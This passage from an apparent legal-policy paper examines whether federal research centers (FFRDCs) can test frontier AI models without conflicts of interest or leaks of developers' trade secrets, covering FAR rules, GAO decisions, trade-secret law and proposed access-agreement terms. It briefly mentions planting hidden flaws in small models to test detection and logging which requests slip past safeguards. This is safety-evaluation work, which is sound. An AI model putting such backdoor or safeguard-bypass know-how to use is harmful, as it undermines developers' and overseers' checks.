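The Energy Department made agreements with many companies, which gives its laboratories real protection, because a laboratory that can switch from OpenAI to Anthropic has less reason to fear offending either. But replacing a model on a classified network could take a long time, and a developer outside the program might still suspect that the laboratories would favor the companies inside it.

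The usual safeguard, a laboratory's duty to disclose its affairs to its sponsor, is weak in this case because the Energy Department arranged the Genesis agreements itself and wants them to succeed. Its contracting officers would have to approve a test paid for by a developer and could then ask about conflicts, but they would be asking about a relationship their own department had promoted.

The simplest safeguard would be to send each model to a laboratory that doesn't use it. For nuclear risks this may be impossible, because the expertise is concentrated at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and all three were to share OpenAI's model. The Department of Energy could instead choose testers who don't use the model in their own research, give every developer's model the same tests, and have the answers graded by people who don't know which company's model produced them. It could also require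 each developer to promise in writing that test results won't affect the laboratory's access to its models or the price the laboratory pays.

Under those terms, a laboratory that relied on a developer's model could probably grade it fairly on tests with clear answers, such as whether the model broke into a computer system. Judgments about how hard to push the model, or when to stop looking for a dangerous ability, would be harder to protect from bias. A tester who wanted good news could stop early, and the report might still be accurate about every test the laboratory ran.

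## The ban on competing with industry

The argument's third premise is that a center will not use a developer's secrets to compete. A developer could trust a center to grade its model fairly and still refuse to hand over the weights, because people who study a model closely may learn how to build a better one.

The FAR's ban on competing with industry is the main support for this premise. The ban consists of four separate rules. All four appear in both the codified FAR and the 2025 text, which Schwabe presents side by side.

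| Rule | What a center may not do | AI conduct it would cover | AI conduct it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privileged access | use privileged information or access to facilities to compete with private firms | building a commercial chatbot with methods learned from a developer's model | telling a rival developer about those methods |
| Bidding | compete with private firms for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC | offering the Army a model in a competition | selling the same model to a hospital |
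| Outside work | work for anyone but its sponsor if private firms offer the work | a routine test for a developer that an audit firm could do | the same test for the sponsor |
| Production | manufacture in quantity without authority from Congress | unclear for software | research prototypes |

The 2025 text turned the privileged-access rule into an outright prohibition. It also widened the bidding rule, which used to cover only responses to an agency's request for proposals and now covers competing for federal contracts in general. A center may still answer requests for information.

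The rules overlap, so the sale to a hospital could still break the privileged-access rule. But none of the four rules prohibits a center from telling one developer what it learned from another, so developers have to rely on confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law for that protection.

### Laboratories that train their own models

A testing center would probably train some models itself. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that its proposed Commerce laboratory might build smaller models from scratch for research. Training its own models would let a center, for example, plant a hidden flaw in a small model and see whether its tests find it.

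Suppose an Energy Department laboratory goes further and trains a capable language model on its supercomputer to help scientists, then posts the weights online for anyone to use. The bidding rule doesn't apply because the laboratory isn't seeking a federal contract, and the outside-work rule doesn't apply because no client ordered the model. The production rule is hard to apply to something that users can copy at almost no cost. But the supercomputer is a government facility, so the laboratory has broken the privileged-access rule if giving away a model counts as competing.

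A company that sells a model similar to a laboratory's would argue that the laboratory is competing with it, since customers would have less reason to pay. The laboratory could answer that transferring new technologies to the private sector is part of its job. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Defense Department's definition of a research laboratory includes this work, and the National Science Foundation uses that definition to classify all the centers. The laboratory has the better argument if the model is a specialized research tool, but a much weaker one if it runs a general-purpose assistant and charges businesses to use it. The sponsor would decide cases in between, and one sponsor, the Energy Department, is itself promoting AI for science.

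A frontier developer would probably care less about the free model than about where the laboratory got its ideas. If the laboratory had also tested the developer's model with access to the weights, a sudden improvement in its own models would look suspicious, and it would be hard to show whether the improvement came from the developer's secrets or from published research. The privileged-access rule forbids the laboratory from using the secrets to improve its own models, but it doesn't require the laboratory to keep its testers apart from its model builders.

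A sponsor could add that requirement to the center's agreement, or forbid a testing center to train any model above a certain size. The size limit would be easier to check, and testers could still train the small models they need. It would also fit the original idea of these centers, which MITRE (2025) describes as giving the government technical, purchasing and policy guidance while industry kept making the products.

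### Licenses and spin-offs

The FAR's provisions on the centers contain no rule about licensing software or founding companies. If a center wrote a program that searches for ways around a model's safeguards, licensing it to every tester on the same terms would help industry more than compete with it. An exclusive license to one testing firm would put the others at a disadvantage, though the center itself wouldn't be competing. Any license could harm a developer if the program included attacks that had worked on the developer's unreleased model, so the center would have to remove those attacks or get the developer's permission.

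The ban doesn't cover a spin-off company unless the company is really part of the center. The company's founders could build the business on what they learned from testing developers' models. If the center kept shares in the company, it would have an organizational conflict of interest whenever it tested a model from one of the company's rivals. Otherwise, the founders would just be former employees.

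### Employees who leave for a rival

The competition ban binds the center, so it wouldn't stop a researcher from spending a year there testing one developer's unreleased models and then taking a job with that developer's main competitor. The FAR's provisions on the centers don't forbid the move or impose a waiting period. The nondisclosure agreements that Part 3 requires are for employees who help agencies with purchasing, so they probably don't cover this researcher.

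The developer would have to rely on the researcher's employment contract with the center, any nondisclosure agreement the researcher signed, and trade-secret law. A nondisclosure agreement can forbid the researcher to reveal how the developer trained its model, but the researcher would still know that a promising method had failed, and that knowledge could save the competitor months of work. A contract that barred the researcher from working for competitors would protect the developer better, but courts in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, generally won't enforce one.

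Congress was concerned about what technical advisers learn, so in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2016 it required the Defense Department to review whether its advisers, including FFRDCs, gained unfair competitive advantages. In an accompanying statement, lawmakers told the department to examine how it used nondisclosure agreements. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO found in 2019 that all five of the department's study centers had conflict-of-interest policies in line with the FAR and the department's guidance. None of Liu's four candidates is a study center, so GAO's finding doesn't cover them.

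A bid protest would rarely help the developer. In GAO's *B-419961.3, B-419961.4* (2022), Science Applications International Corporation challenged NASA's award of a computer services contract to Leidos, which had a former NASA official help with its proposal. GAO denied the protest because the nonpublic information Leidos had access to wasn't competitively useful, according to PubKGroup's *Courts, Boards, & GAO*. The case involved a former government official rather than a scientist from a center, but an AI company would also have to show that its secrets had given the competitor a real advantage. That would be hard because AI methods go out of date quickly.

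A sponsor could reduce the risk by limiting how many people at the center see the weights and by paying departing testers to wait, say, six months before joining another developer. The waiting period might put off recruits, who could already earn much more at an AI company.

### Who can enforce the ban

The sponsor is the main enforcer of the ban because it writes the ban into its agreement with the center and approves the center's work. Competitors can also enforce part of the ban through bid protests, as two GAO decisions involving Sandia National Laboratories show.

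In 1991 the Air Force wanted a device that could emit powerful microwaves for testing. Kaman Sciences won the contract with a $4.7 million proposal that included $1.9 million of work by Sandia. The proposed design needed only one switch. Energy Compression Research, a losing bidder whose $6.7 million device had to coordinate 216 switches, protested that Sandia had no right to compete.

The Air Force answered that the bidding ban applied only when a center was the main contractor, and that the Energy Department, Sandia's sponsor, had approved the work. GAO rejected both arguments in *B-243650.2* (1991). It held that even as a subcontractor, a center competes if its part in a bid affects the competition enough, both technically and in cost. Sandia supplied the critical technology and accounted for 40 percent of the cost. The sponsor's approval was not enough because it rested on general assurances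 that Sandia would not be competing. Kaman had requested the approval after submitting its proposal, without mentioning the Air Force contract.

GAO left the contract in place and awarded Energy Compression only the costs of its proposal and protest. The company had protested too late to stop the work automatically, and the contract was about half finished by the time GAO ruled.

A competitor did better six years later, after the Coast Guard hired Logicon for fire-safety research with Sandia as a subcontractor. Hughes, a losing bidder, complained, and the Coast Guard ended Logicon's contract and gave the work to Hughes. Logicon protested, pointing out that Sandia's staff would work only 11.8 percent of the hours. GAO looked instead at Sandia's 29 percent share of the cost and the fact that six of the project's 11 key people were from Sandia. In *Logicon RDA* (1997), GAO upheld the Coast Guard's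 decision and held that the agency buying the work, rather than the center's sponsor, must judge whether a center is competing with private industry.

If a company teamed up with a center to sell AI security tools to the government, these decisions would give a rival bidder a good chance of getting the award canceled, at least if it protested quickly. They wouldn't help a developer that loses ordinary customers to a product built on its secrets, because only bidders can protest.

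The courts recently applied that limit in a case about AI. Percipient.ai challenged a task order from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, although it had never submitted a bid. It argued that the agency had failed to consider its AI platform and so ignored a legal preference for commercial products. The full Federal Circuit, the appeals court for contract disputes, ruled against the company in August 2025 (Pillsbury, *No Bid, No Protest*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2026, which left the rule in place (Bleicher, Broder and colleagues, 2026, *Supreme Court Declines Review in Percipient.ai*). To bring such a challenge, a company must be an actual or prospective bidder, whatever law it says the agency broke.

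### Private testers and the existing-sources test

Private AI testers could make the opposite complaint, that a center is taking their work. They could cite the existing-sources test, which applies when an agency creates a center or changes a center's basic purpose. The agency must also define the center's mission clearly enough to separate the center's work from work that belongs to other organizations.

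The Federation of American Scientists has tried to show that its proposed Commerce laboratory would pass this test. It points out that the Software Engineering Institute focuses on defense, that Commerce's cybersecurity center deals with security rather than general testing, and that Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley mainly use AI to advance science. It accepts that AI companies' laboratories study some of the same questions, but says the government needs experts who can act in the public interest.

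This comparison leaves out the most obvious alternatives, independent testers such as METR and commercial ones such as Scale. The auditors that developers have promised to hire will soon join them. Commerce would need to explain why it couldn't pay these testers to do the work.

The Defense Business Board, a group of business leaders who advise the Pentagon, concluded in 2016 that for-profit firms could supply most of the technical services that once came only from FFRDCs. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the board still saw good reasons to use an FFRDC, including avoiding conflicts of interest and handling companies' confidential information. AI testing involves both concerns. For example, Meta owns almost half of Scale, and METR had to let OpenAI review its GPT-5 report.

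The Professional Services Council, the trade association for government contractors, disputes this reasoning for systems engineering. It says that reforms in 2009 produced many capable, conflict-free private firms. The same could happen in AI testing if enough auditors refused developers' money, which would weaken the case for a new center. For now, few such firms exist, and the case for a center is strongest for tests that use classified benchmarks.

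Under the outside-work rule, an existing center should also turn down a developer's request for a paid test if a private auditor offers the same test, because the work would be available from the private sector. Liu's plan avoids this problem because the centers' own sponsor, the Defense Department, would order the tests. If testing commercial models changed a center's basic purpose, however, the department would first have to apply the existing-sources test. It would probably say that the work fell within the center's current mission, and GAO has read such missions broadly. In *B-237779* (1990), GAO found that Lincoln Laboratory's defense-centered charter allowed it to help the Federal Aviation Administration choose sites for weather radar.

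A private tester would have trouble taking its complaint to court. The closest precedent involves the International Genomics Consortium, a nonprofit that processed tissue samples for a National Cancer Institute research program. In 2011 the institute merged the program with two others and put the company that ran its FFRDC in charge of all three. The consortium sued, but Judge Allegra (2012) ruled in *International Genomics Consortium v. The United States* that it couldn't challenge the transfer because it had never wanted to run the combined program and wasn't qualified to.

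A testing firm that can assess hacking skills but not biological risks would face the same problem if Commerce gave one center the whole job. In 2026 the Court of Federal Claims again required a company to show that it could perform the work it wanted to compete for, according to SmallGovCon's *"I Could Have Competed" Won't Cut It* (2026).

Another ruling that year was more encouraging for private firms. The company Strategi had offered the government further work under a federal small-business research program. The court found it more likely than not that the government had turned the offer down, asked for the company's code, and kept developing something similar with other contractors. That was enough for the court to hear the protest, according to Inside Government Contracts' *COFC Finds Jurisdiction Over SBIR Protest* (2026). The court compared the case to its earlier reviews of agencies'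 decisions to bring work in-house. A private tester would thus be in a better position to protest if an agency had asked for its test software before giving the job to a center.

The genomics dispute also suggests that a complaint can work without a lawsuit. The company in charge had planned to give all the sample work to the consortium's only rival without a competition, but it decided to hold one nine days after the consortium complained to the institute.

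### Mission creep

Contractors have complained for decades that centers drift beyond their original purpose. Federal law lets agencies give a center work without the competition that other contracts require, and in 1997 the Defense Science Board, a group of Pentagon advisers, called this exemption unjustified for much of the centers' work. In *PSC Questions Scope of DHS FFRDC* (2015), the Professional Services Council objected that the planned Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center could provide commercially available services without competing for them. Homeland Security went ahead with the center anyway.

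In 2019 the council asked senators to cut the Defense Department's use of its centers. Federal News Network reported the council's complaint that centers were taking work that companies could do equally well for less. The council speaks for companies that would gain from the cuts, but it accepted that centers could properly do basic research and some "trusted agent" work, in which a center advises the government from the inside. Independent testing of AI models would arguably fall into one of these categories.

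In the same article, John Weiler, who headed an industry group on information technology purchasing, made the more serious accusation that MITRE had advised agencies and then won contracts to carry out its advice. His main example was an Army intelligence system. He said MITRE had concluded that no commercial product could meet the Army's needs, and that Palantir had then proved in court that such products existed. MITRE replied that the Defense Department assigned its work through a strong review process, which GAO had examined favorably. The quoted reply didn't address Palantir. An AI center that had spent years building its own test software could make a similar mistake if an agency asked it whether to buy a commercial alternative.

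Criticism continued in March 2026, when a report card from the Ronald Reagan Institute urged the Pentagon to audit its laboratories and centers for work that duplicates or competes with industry. Eric Snelgrove, a contributor, told Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026) that the government would still need independent experts and testing. A June study based on visits to 30 sites found the Pentagon's research system "fundamentally sound" but too slow to keep up with commercial technology, according to Defense News' *The Pentagon's research infrastructure is deteriorating, study finds* (2026).

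Agencies and Congress restrain the centers' growth. The Energy Department requires an in-depth review before one of its Office of Science laboratories takes on outside work worth more than 20 percent of the laboratory's operating budget. Every year since 1993, Congress has barred the Defense Department from establishing new centers, so a plan like Liu's has to use existing ones.

Congress's cap on the staff-years the Defense Department can use at its centers could be a bigger obstacle than Liu suggests. Defense officials told GAO in 2018 that demand for the centers already far exceeded the limit and that they were postponing work to later years, so even a small testing program would have to displace other work. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the cap doesn't count work for other agencies. Homeland Security or Commerce could therefore pay a defense center to test models outside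 the cap, provided that no private firm could do the job.

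## Access to companies' secrets: the special relationship and its legal limits

The competition rules don't stop a center from passing one developer's secrets to another, so the argument relies heavily on its fourth premise, that a center may lawfully receive a developer's secrets and must protect them. A center may receive them because a company can show its own secrets to anyone it chooses, and a center whose sponsor has approved the work needs no special law to look at them. The duty to protect them is less certain, because most of the laws on companies' secrets apply to federal officials or to data that companies deliver under government contracts.

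### What "supplier data" covers

A sentence in section 35.017 gives a center access to "Government and supplier data" so that it can "discharge its responsibilities to the sponsoring agency." The sentence doesn't require any company to hand anything over.

The section doesn't define "supplier" either. The word ordinarily means a company that sells to the government, such as a jet manufacturer whose cost records the Air Force already holds. A developer that volunteers an unreleased model for testing isn't selling it to the government. Some frontier developers are also federal contractors, but a contract to provide a chatbot to an agency wouldn't obviously make the weights of next year's model supplier data.

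The Department of Energy's standard contract clause, *Federally Funded Research and Development Center Sponsoring Agreement* (2024), is clearer. Under it, a laboratory's contractor "may be provided access" to such data, so somebody who controls the data has to provide it. Both texts most naturally mean that the government may share data it lawfully holds with a center more freely than with other contractors. Neither gives a center a right to a private company's files.

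Even for companies that were plainly suppliers, the Defense Department didn't treat the FAR's sentence as enough. In a 2020 review, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, GAO found that researchers at the centers generally needed a nondisclosure agreement with each company whose data they wanted, even when the department already had the data. The obstacle was the Trade Secrets Act, which forbids federal officials to disclose companies' secrets without authority. Some of the department's databases contained records from hundreds of contractors.

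This could stop a study. In 2017 the Software Engineering Institute, one of Liu's four candidates, was studying the cost and timing of defense software. The office responsible for the relevant database advised the researchers to write to every company with data in it. They sent about 100 requests and received no replies, partly because the companies had nothing to gain by answering, so the institute had to do without updated data.

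Other centers had arranged access in advance. The Air Force's space contracts required its main contractors to share information directly with the Aerospace Corporation's center. Lincoln Laboratory had a blanket nondisclosure agreement with its sponsor and signed separate agreements with some companies. In both cases access depended on written agreements, and FFRDC status alone wasn't enough.

### Two defense laws on sharing without consent

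Congress once let the Defense Department share contractors' sensitive information with a center without the contractors' consent. Section 235 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2017, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Use of federally funded research and development centers* (2020), created a three-year pilot program that allowed this for work under the center's contract. The center and its parent had to agree to use the information only for that work and to take "all precautions necessary" against leaks. They could not use it to compete for government or private business, or to support the center's other research. The center's staff also had to agree to follow federal ethics laws and the Trade Secrets Act.

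Those terms were better than anything in the FAR's provisions on the centers, but the department did little to check compliance. By September 2019, six centers had enrolled 33 projects. GAO found that only two of the six had produced the required certification that their parent organizations reviewed researchers' financial disclosures every year. None of the six agreements covered what staff who helped choose contractors should do if a bidder approached them about a job. The office running the pilot hadn't known about either gap.

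The department agreed to fix these problems, but the pilot ended before it did, and GAO closed both recommendations as not implemented. The department asked the centers and their sponsors whether anyone had mishandled data, and they reported no violations. That is mildly reassuring, though these are the same organizations that would have committed or missed any violations.

The pilot wouldn't have helped much with AI testing, because it covered information "owned by other contractors of the Department of Defense" and let officials share only what they already had. Congress repealed it on December 23, 2024, according to the current U.S. Code.

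Another defense law, still in force in the U.S. Code, generally lets a contractor stop the government from releasing the contractor's privately developed technical data to outsiders. In 2009 Congress made an exception for a "covered Government support contractor," meaning one whose main job under its contract is to give the government independent advice or technical help on a program. The exception applies to technical data "delivered under a contract," according to *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplements*, a notice about the rules that implement it, so it wouldn't cover a model that a company volunteered.

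The law's definition of a support contractor is still the best template for an AI testing agreement. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the contractor can't be affiliated with the company running the program or with that company's direct competitors. It must sign a nondisclosure agreement with the owner of the data and promise not to use the data to compete with the owner for any public or private contract. It must also accept that the owner may sue it for damages. With those terms, an AI developer could sue the testing center itself, without having to persuade the sponsor to act on its behalf. The ban on affiliation would also rule out a center whose parent company built rival models, but not one whose parent only took a rival's donations.

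### The agreement that the conflict rules require

The FAR's conflict-of-interest rules in subpart 9.5 contain a more general protection. A contractor that sees other companies' proprietary information while providing advisory services to the government must agree with those companies to protect the information for as long as it remains proprietary and to use it only for the purpose for which they provided it. The contracting officer must get copies of these agreements and make sure the parties have properly signed them.

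Testing a model for a sponsor would probably count as an advisory service, so Liu's plan would probably trigger this rule. If the developer hired the center directly, the rule probably wouldn't apply, because the center would be working for the developer, not the government.

The rule also isn't meant to protect information that a company has furnished "voluntarily without limitations on its use." Every developer in the current system participates voluntarily, so one that sent its weights to a center before completing the paperwork to limit their use might not be protected.

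### The Trade Secrets Act and center staff

The Trade Secrets Act, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, is a criminal law that applies to federal officers and employees. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must be removed from their jobs. The act also names a few outsiders, such as people acting for the Federal Housing Finance Agency and private employees on temporary assignment to an agency, but it does not mention contractors' staff in general or the staff of FFRDCs.

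The omission is probably meaningful. The law against leaking crop information, in the same chapter, covers any "person acting for or on behalf of the United States," but the Trade Secrets Act has no such phrase. A manual from the Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section describes the act as covering disclosure "by a government employee." Congress would have had little reason to require center staff in the pilot to agree to be subject to the act if it already applied to them.

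So a scientist at Lincoln Laboratory who leaked a developer's training methods probably wouldn't be violating the Trade Secrets Act, though a Defense Department official who received the same information in a report and leaked it would be. A sponsor could have testers promise to obey the act, as the pilot did, but a prosecutor probably couldn't charge a tester with breaking that promise unless a statute made it a crime.

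Other criminal laws do apply to center staff. Federal law punishes trade-secret theft by anyone with heavy fines and what the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* calls "lengthy prison terms", up to 10 years for ordinary commercial theft and 15 for theft that benefits a foreign government. Model weights should qualify as a trade secret, since the U.S. Code's *Definitions* section covers "all forms and types" of business, scientific and technical information. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, so companies have another reason to sign an agreement before sending anything.

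These laws are aimed at people who steal on purpose, so a tester who left a laptop on a train or described a developer's methods too freely at a conference would be unlikely to face charges under them.

### Suing the center

A developer could sue over the laptop for breach of a nondisclosure agreement, because a contract claim doesn't usually require proof of bad intent. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also lets the owner of a misappropriated trade secret sue in federal court, and the court can order the offender to stop and to pay damages. MIT, Carnegie Mellon, MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, which run the four centers in Liu's plan, are all private organizations that a developer could sue.

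A state university would be harder to sue. In *Regents of the University of California v. Doe* (1997), a scientist claimed that the university had broken an agreement to employ him at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which it then operated for the Energy Department. The Supreme Court held that the university had a state's immunity from such suits in federal court, even though the department had agreed to cover the university's losses. The university still runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, so a developer would want it to waive that immunity before giving the lab a model.

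Trade-secret law also creates no right to sue over otherwise lawful activity by a government body. If a sponsor lawfully ordered a center to hand over a developer's secrets, the developer couldn't sue the sponsor under the 2016 act, and the center would argue that it shared the government's protection because it was following orders.

The other exception protects whistleblowers, who may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The text published by govinfo, the government's document service, counts contractors as employees for this purpose. An employer that omits notice of this right from its confidentiality agreements can't collect extra damages or attorney fees from an employee who wasn't notified. This exception is good for the public because it gives a tester who thinks a developer has broken the law a safe way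 to report it.

### What Chrysler and Monsanto could recover

Once the sponsor has the secrets, a developer's rights depend largely on two Supreme Court cases. The first, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), concerns the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The act's fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from someone else. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Model weights would qualify easily if the developer had that assurance in writing. A center's findings are less certain to qualify, because a court might treat a test that an agency ordered as the agency's own work rather than information obtained from someone else.

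Model weights that never leave the center may be outside the Freedom of Information Act altogether. The Supreme Court held in *Forsham v. Harris* (1980) that a private organization's data don't become agency records just because a federal agency paid for the research. But some federal contracts make the contractor's records government property, so a developer would have to check the center's contract.

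In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler tried to use the exemption to stop the government from releasing reports that outsiders had requested on affirmative action at one of its plants. Chrysler had to file such reports because it was a defense contractor. The Supreme Court held that the exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but don't require it to. It also held that a company can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act, which is a criminal law, but can ask a court to review the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. The court can then block a release that would violate the Trade Secrets Act.

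A developer could therefore stop a sponsor from publishing the developer's secrets if it found out in time. A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to warn a company before they release its confidential information in response to a request. The order doesn't require a warning when one agency passes a file to another. A developer can't use *Chrysler* against the center itself, because the Administrative Procedure Act governs agencies and not private operators.

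The second case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), shows when a company can get compensation. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data to register its pesticides. Congress later let the agency use such data when considering competitors' applications and disclose some of it to the public. Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property.

The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for what it takes. But Monsanto's rights depended on what the law had promised when the company submitted each set of data:

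| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Possible claim for compensation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| before October 1972 | no express promise of confidentiality | no |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | an express promise to protect data marked as trade secrets | yes |
| after September 1978 | advance notice that EPA could use and disclose the data | no |

The Court added that the Trade Secrets Act doesn't guarantee confidentiality to a company that submits data. It also refused to block the new rules, so Monsanto would have to let EPA go ahead and then seek compensation in another court.

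A developer that volunteered a model without a written promise of confidentiality would be in Monsanto's position before 1972, and one that signed a form letting the government use the results for any lawful purpose would be in Monsanto's position after 1978. Executive Order 14409 would be a weak basis for a claim because it creates no enforceable rights. Even a developer with a strong claim might wait years for payment, which wouldn't make the secret private again.

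### Who can enforce the sponsoring agreement

The sponsoring agreement contains many of the promises that would reassure a developer, including the ban on competing for federal contracts. But the agreement is "between the Government and the FFRDC," according to the FAR text on CustomsMobile, so the developer isn't a party to it. Ordinarily, an outsider can enforce a contract only if the parties intended to benefit that outsider directly.

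Courts are reluctant to find that intention in government contracts. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug companies had signed agreements with the government that capped the prices they charged certain clinics. A county that ran such clinics sued, claiming the companies had overcharged it. The Supreme Court ruled that the county couldn't sue, although the clinics were the obvious beneficiaries of the price caps. A developer would have a weaker case than the county, because sponsoring agreements exist mainly to serve the sponsor.

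The sponsor and the center can also change their agreement without asking the developer. For example, a sponsor might relax the limits on outside work during a test, and the developer might never hear about it.

### The duty of full disclosure to the sponsor

Section 35.017 also requires a center "to have full disclosure of its affairs to the sponsoring agency." This requirement is sound, because a sponsor can't supervise a center or notice its conflicts of interest without knowing what it does and who pays it. But the section doesn't define "affairs." On a narrow reading, the sponsor is entitled to know which models a center has tested, for whom and on what terms. On a broad reading, it could ask for anything in the center's files, including training methods that a developer explained in confidence. The sponsor controls the center's money, so the center would probably have to accept the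 sponsor's reading.

If the sponsor ordered the test, the definition hardly matters, because the sponsor is paying for the center's report. The FAR's standard data clause also gives the government unlimited rights in data that a contractor first produces under its contract, unless the contract changes this. Such data would include the center's logs of a model's answers, which could show exactly which requests get past the developer's safeguards.

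A center could therefore keep a developer's secrets from every competitor, pass them to the government, and still comply fully with its duties. The Trade Secrets Act wouldn't necessarily stop agencies from then sharing the secrets with one another for official purposes, because it punishes only disclosure "not authorized by law."

Government agencies also have their own reasons to want these details. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies in the voluntary framework might face "more probing questions" about their models' architecture, training data, and the results of the companies' own attempts to break the models' safeguards. In a memorandum signed three days after Executive Order 14409, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Officials who read a model's test report might therefore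 soon be negotiating to buy it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government can act quickly against a model. In the week of June 12, 2026, Anthropic widely released Claude Fable 5 but restricted the more capable Mythos 5 to a small group because of its hacking skills. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the Commerce Department sent the company an export control directive to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

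The directive didn't specify the security concern. Anthropic called the matter a "misunderstanding," according to *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review.

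Nothing in these accounts suggests that an FFRDC was involved. But suppose a center had tested Fable 5 in May and found that it could exploit a common flaw in hospital software. The center would have reported this to its sponsor, which could have told Commerce. Commerce could then have relied on the finding without showing it to Anthropic. The FAR's provisions on FFRDCs would not have prevented any of this or required anyone to warn the company.

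If a model really could shut down hospitals, the government should find out and be able to act, and a tester that promised to hide such a result would be useless to the public. Refusing to be tested wouldn't have protected Anthropic, since Commerce acted without any publicly known test by a center. A good report might have helped the company, which could have spent those 18 days arguing about a logged experiment instead of guessing what worried the government.

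The main problem for developers is the lack of a procedure. A company could plan for a process in which a dangerous finding led to a warning, a chance to respond and then a decision. Without one, anything it shows a tester might contribute to a sudden, unexplained order, so it has a reason to volunteer as little information as possible.

The Federation of American Scientists' plan for a Commerce Department laboratory would make this problem worse unless the contract dealt with it. The laboratory would both test models and advise on export controls, which its sponsor imposes.

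### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

Moving the tests to the Defense Department wouldn't solve the problem. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had flagged Anthropic as a supply chain risk before the export controls began. As of July 1, the government still hadn't explained the controls to the company. The order of events doesn't prove that the Pentagon's action led to the controls, which came from another department.

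All four centers in Liu's plan have Defense Department sponsors. If one of them had held Claude's weights during the dispute, it would have had a duty of full disclosure to the department that had labeled the developer a risk. Officials might have wanted evidence of the model's failures to defend that label, or details of its design to use in negotiations. Asking the center for either wouldn't necessarily have broken any rule, because the conflict-of-interest rules for contractors don't bind the department itself.

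Liu answers such worries by saying that a different office would produce the evidence, but that may not be true for one of the four centers, the Center for Communications and Computing. GAO listed the NSA's director of research as the center's primary sponsor in 2020. If he or she still is, the center would owe full disclosure to the same agency whose director decides which models the government will designate.

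The dispute also shows why a developer can't rely on good relations with its tester's sponsor. If a company shared its secrets with a center while the department was a satisfied customer, and fell out with the department a year later, the center would still have those secrets.

### Terms for a model access agreement

A contract could close most of these gaps, but it would need signatures from the developer, the center's operator and a federal contracting officer with authority to bind the government. Neither the center nor an official without that authority could bind the sponsoring agency.

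| Gap in the law | Contract term |
| --- | --- |
| "Supplier data" gives no clear rules for a volunteer's model | The developer lists what it is sharing, for which tests and until what date. The center returns or destroys everything else. |
| The Trade Secrets Act probably doesn't cover center staff | Each tester signs a nondisclosure agreement with the developer that includes the whistleblower notice. The operator accepts liability for leaks, including careless ones, and a state university waives its immunity. |
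| The Freedom of Information Act allows agencies to withhold secrets but doesn't require it | The sponsor promises in writing to withhold marked material and to warn the developer before any release. |
| A developer can claim compensation only if it had an express promise | The contracting officer signs an express promise of confidentiality that covers every agency receiving the material. |
| The developer can't enforce the sponsoring agreement | The access agreement repeats the bans on competing and on other uses, and names the developer as a party that can enforce them. |
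| "Full disclosure" has no clear limit | The sponsor receives the findings, the methods and any conflicts of interest. It doesn't receive weights, source code or training data. |
| The government gets unlimited rights in test logs | The contract limits the government's rights in logs that would reveal the developer's secrets. |
| Agencies can use results against a developer without warning | The developer gets the findings, with classified details removed if necessary, and a fixed time to respond before another agency relies on them. In an emergency it gets them at the same time. |
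| The sponsor may be a customer of the developer or in a dispute with it | The sponsor may not use the results to negotiate purchases or to gain an advantage in unrelated disputes. |
| Nobody checks whether the center follows the terms | An outside auditor checks every year and reports to the developer as well as the sponsor. |

The parties could handle disagreements about which material counts as secret by borrowing a procedure from a proposed FAR rule on companies' bids, which Greenberg Traurig describes. An agency that doubted a company's confidentiality marking would have to notify the company in writing and give it up to 60 days to justify the marking. The agency would have to honor the marking until any dispute was over. The rule would cover only information connected with federal purchasing, so a testing agreement would have to include the procedure in its own terms.

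The limit on how agencies use the results would be the hardest term to negotiate, and it shouldn't go further than the table suggests. Courts are unwilling to read a contract as giving up the government's power to regulate unless the wording is unmistakable, and no sponsor should agree to such wording. The contract also couldn't keep findings from a congressional committee with a subpoena. A developer could reasonably ask for a procedure, but not for a promise that a bad result would have no consequences.

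The public also has an interest in the confidentiality terms. If they covered the findings as well as the secrets, a developer could suppress a bad result, as OpenAI could have done through its right to review METR's report on GPT-5. The agreement should therefore bar the developer from marking the conclusion of any test as secret.

The parties would also need to agree on terms before a model was ready. GAO found that when the Defense Department added the pilot's protections to its centers' agreements, resolving questions and updating the text took between a few weeks and seven months. A sponsor would therefore need a standard agreement that each company could sign once, well before its first test.

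## Companies that already share secrets with these centers

Airlines, carmakers and rocket companies have given sensitive data to FFRDCs or to the organizations that run them, knowing that their rivals' data would go to the same place. Their experience is the best evidence on whether competing AI developers would do the same. It also helps separate the effect of the FFRDC rules from the effects of contracts, governing boards and commercial pressure.

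### Flight data from rival airlines

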